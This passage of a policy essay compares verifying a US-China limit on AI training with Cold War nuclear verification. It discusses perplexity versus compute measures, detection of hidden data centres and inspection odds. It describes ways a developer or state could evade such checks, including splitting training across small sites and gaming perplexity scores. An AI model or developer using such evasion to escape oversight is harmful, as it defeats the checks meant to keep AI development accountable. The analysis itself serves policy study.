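The Cold War cases supply some of the missing evidence on benefits. For verification, the closest precedents are the seismologists' stations in Kazakhstan and the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, offer the experiment as a model for checking AI commitments, probably by tracking the use of computing power. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites it as proof that adversaries can develop verification together while they compete over the technology. The experiment does prove this, but the two governments had signed the Threshold Treaty fourteen years earlier, and their scientists were measuring a physical quantity, explosive yield, against a limit set in a treaty. AI researchers have no such treaty or limit, and they have not yet agreed on what quantity to measure.

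AI incident reporting resembles the accidents agreement of 1971 and the navies' agreement of 1972, which were useful and did not require anyone to explain how a weapon worked. But unlike a near-collision between warships, which both crews witness, an AI accident may be known only to the company that had it. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the parties would have to settle what counts as an incident, how serious it must be, and who tells whom. The September 2026 agreement between Washington and Beijing has not publicly settled these questions. American officials might learn from China here, since RAND notes that all three of the AI regulations China had in early 2025 required some form of incident reporting.

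Shared tests of dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, are more like checks of one-point safety than like the British team's measurement of the temperature in the T-3 fusion machine. Nobody could check one-point safety without learning how the warhead was built. Artsimovich wanted his British visitors to succeed, but a company whose model turns out to be good at designing pathogens may not want a rival state to know it, and the visitors would have to bring expert knowledge of pathogens to find out. Rivals could more safely compare tests for harmless failings, such as a tendency to state falsehoods.

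Methods for making models safer resemble the locks and the later warhead exchanges, though the comparison has the flaw that RAND identifies. General scientific exchange resembles the détente agreements and fusion research, which had no visible effect on arms control. This comparison is also imperfect, because officials chose those subjects to keep military knowledge out of the exchanges, whereas the United States and China are competing over general AI research itself. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers work together on AI more than researchers from any other two countries, and that in 2017 China became the Americans' largest foreign partner in AI safety papers. If contact alone produced agreements, we would expect the two countries to have more of them by now.

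In a *China Daily* article summarised by ITIF, a Washington think tank, Daniel Castro recommends joint research, incident reporting and red-team testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. He compares this with US-Soviet work on nuclear safety during the Cold War. The comparison supports incident reporting. But the United States shared little about its safeguards with the Soviet Union beyond the idea of locks on nuclear weapons, and close work between laboratories came only after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

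### Checking a limit on training

If Washington and Beijing each declared that no company in their country would train a model beyond a certain limit, and gave a joint team of researchers a year to work out how to check compliance, the team would face the same questions as the Geneva experts of 1958.

The experts at least knew what they were limiting. An AI agreement could limit several things, and in late 2026 two of the leading American companies publicly disagreed about one of them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores, although they would show competitors where the company stood.

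A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If it gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. The loss L is the average over all the tokens, and perplexity is e to the power L. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Better models have lower perplexity.

On 4 December, Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in return and called loss an excellent research tool, but thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) explains the drawbacks with figures.

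The loss score covers only pretraining, in which a model learns from a mass of text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on a composite measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower ability score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. A company could also make its loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend.

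The score is also hard to compare between companies because it depends on how a model splits text into tokens, as thezvi (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 2,000, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200. Their average losses per token are 2 and 1.67, so their perplexities are about 7.4 and 5.3. Scoring by the character instead of the token would remove that difference, just as the Geneva delegations might have agreed on one seismometer. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also expect that a third party could easily make a common set of test passages.

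Cheating is harder to rule out. Larsen and colleagues imagine a company training a very capable model never to use the letter Z, so that it gives every word with a Z a probability of zero and its perplexity becomes infinite. Auditors would catch that, but subtler tricks exist, and it may not be clear what counts as a trick. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on perplexity as part of a larger set of rules, and Pachocki had suggested combining it with other measurements.

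This dispute looks like the one in 1959, when American and Soviet seismologists fitted different lines to the same few data points. It is friendlier, because each side has answered the other with data and both want some common limit. But if two American companies that largely agree about the danger cannot yet settle on a measure, a joint American and Chinese team is unlikely to do so in a year. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already suggested three other measures in September: how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power.

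The team might therefore start with the amount of computation used in training, which at least depends on machines that inspectors can count. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that inspectors could mostly detect sites that nobody is hiding if they have the computing power of at least about 10,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. Inspectors could not rule out hidden sites with the power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

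An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. At 40 percent of that rate, a hidden site with 100,000 of them, the top of the undetectable range, could do 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. A site with 10,000 would need about 290 days. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about any model they trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a rule that President Trump revoked in 2025. The larger site would need eight years for 10²⁸ operations, so the team could be fairly confident of checking a limit that high, but it would allow a hundred times as much computation as a limit of 10²⁶. The negotiators of 1960 had a similar choice when they left out underground tests below magnitude 4.75.

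Small earthquakes also have a counterpart in data centres that answer customers' questions. These run thousands of chips day and night, as do data centres training new models, and the two can be hard to tell apart from outside. A government could build as many of the question-answering kind as it liked, whereas earthquakes occurred naturally.

A state could hide a training run by splitting it among many small sites, much as a tester might try to muffle a bomb in a cavity. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that buying the chips would still leave a trail, and financial investigators already look for people who break up payments to stay below a reporting threshold. Finding one site can also expose the rest. The paper cites New START, which allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, as a precedent. If a cheater uses one of 2,000 data centres, 18 random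 visits have about a 1 percent chance of finding it. If the cheater spreads the work over 40 of them, the chance of finding at least one is about 30 percent. The paper accepts that none of its methods alone would defeat a determined state.

The access inspectors need depends on the measure. Counting chips requires entering the building. Checking perplexity, according to Larsen and colleagues, may require reading the company's training methods and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed that such access is sensitive even between American organizations. METR, an American evaluator, saw internal evidence at Anthropic. To avoid helping other developers, the company then redacted most of what METR had found most informative. An American company is unlikely to show a Chinese inspector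 what it would not let METR publish.

The best answer from the Cold War is equipment that records only what the parties have agreed. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, which revived Eisenhower's idea of observation flights. Observers could use only certified sensors of a fixed resolution, and the host could insist on supplying the aircraft. For AI, the equivalent might be a device on the chips that reports only the number of operations, or a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing why. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls it a central research challenge to prove compliance while revealing as little as possible. Such tools seem the most useful thing for a joint team to work on now, because neither side has reason to trust a device that the other built alone.

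### Where AI differs from nuclear weapons

Many critics think it is misleading to compare AI with nuclear weapons. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw on the comparison, lists their objections: AI has uses across the whole economy, it is digital and hard to detect, private organisations develop it, people disagree about its risks, and it changes quickly and unpredictably. She replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two things are not closely alike, because we also learn something by finding out that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

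Private ownership of AI makes it hard to copy the test-site experiments, in which each government exploded its own bomb. Companies have begun to propose their own limits, but these are vague. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made a proposal on 30 November without saying where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Governments can settle these details if they want to. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, international inspectors visit private chemical plants. Private ownership also has an advantage, because private parties can share data before their governments have agreed on anything, as the seismologists' work in Kazakhstan showed.

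Software is also easy to copy, which is a more serious problem. A trained model fits on a few disks, and nobody can count copies the way satellites counted missile silos. AI is closer to the smallpox virus, whose two official holders could never prove that nobody had kept a vial. The usual proposal is to limit training, which needs large numbers of chips, and rely on security measures to prevent copying. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that states have decades of experience monitoring rivals, and that AI is well suited to remote monitoring using cryptography. This is persuasive for data centres that governments declare, but it doesn't address hidden ones, where most cheating would presumably happen.

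The speed of AI progress may be the hardest difference to deal with. The Threshold Treaty took sixteen years to enter into force, but a kiloton still meant the same explosive yield at the end of that time. A limit on computation restricts AI less and less as developers learn to get more ability out of each operation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of ability rose almost twice as fast in the last two years it covers as in the two years before. That comparison is rough, because an index built from test scores has no natural unit. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies under a cap would keep discovering better methods without using them, so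 a company that broke the cap could catch up very quickly.

Governments can move fast once they want to. Negotiators finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in ten days in July 1963, but they could do so because it needed no inspections. A limit on AI training would need them. Research on how to check such a limit takes years and doesn't depend on where the limit is set, so it makes sense to begin before leaders ask for it. Even with that research done, negotiators would have to revise the limit every few months.

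### Predictions

These predictions follow from the Cold War pattern, and each could turn out to be wrong. The deadline, where one is useful, is the end of 2029.

Joint research will not by itself bring about a binding limit on AI training. Leaders on both sides will have to want one first, probably because of an accident or a shared fear. It would be evidence against this prediction if a government that had rejected limits changed its mind soon after a joint experiment and gave the results as its reason, with no new leader or disaster in between.

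If the two governments agree on a limit they intend to verify, it is perhaps a little more likely than not that some of the methods will come from earlier joint work by American and Chinese researchers. The case for joint research rests mostly on this prediction. The prediction fails if the inspectors rely on tools that each country developed alone, as Washington relied on its Vela programme in 1962.

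The first detailed agreement will be on incident reporting, and it will list the events that each side must report. If the two sides sign a limit on training or on what models can do before they agree on such a list, that would count against this prediction.

When relations between Beijing and Washington next worsen badly, the two governments will cut official scientific exchanges before they close the incident channel. In 1980, the Cold War rivals dropped seminars but kept the missile limits. If either government closes the channel and leaves the exchanges alone, the lesson from détente does not carry over to AI.

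American and Chinese officials will not jointly test an unreleased model for dangerous abilities before 2030. They may compare methods, or test models that anyone can download. One joint test of an unreleased model, with results that both governments accept, would refute this prediction and suggest that the secrecy surrounding warheads is a poor guide to AI.

The last prediction is that the first serious joint study of how to check a training limit will find the task harder than the politicians who ordered the study had said. Opponents of a limit will then quote the study, as McCone used the new test data to argue against a full test ban in 1959. If the study finds that inspectors could detect smaller hidden sites than *How to Catch a GPU* describes as detectable, and the governments then lower the limit they are discussing, joint research will have worked better for AI than it did for the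 test ban.
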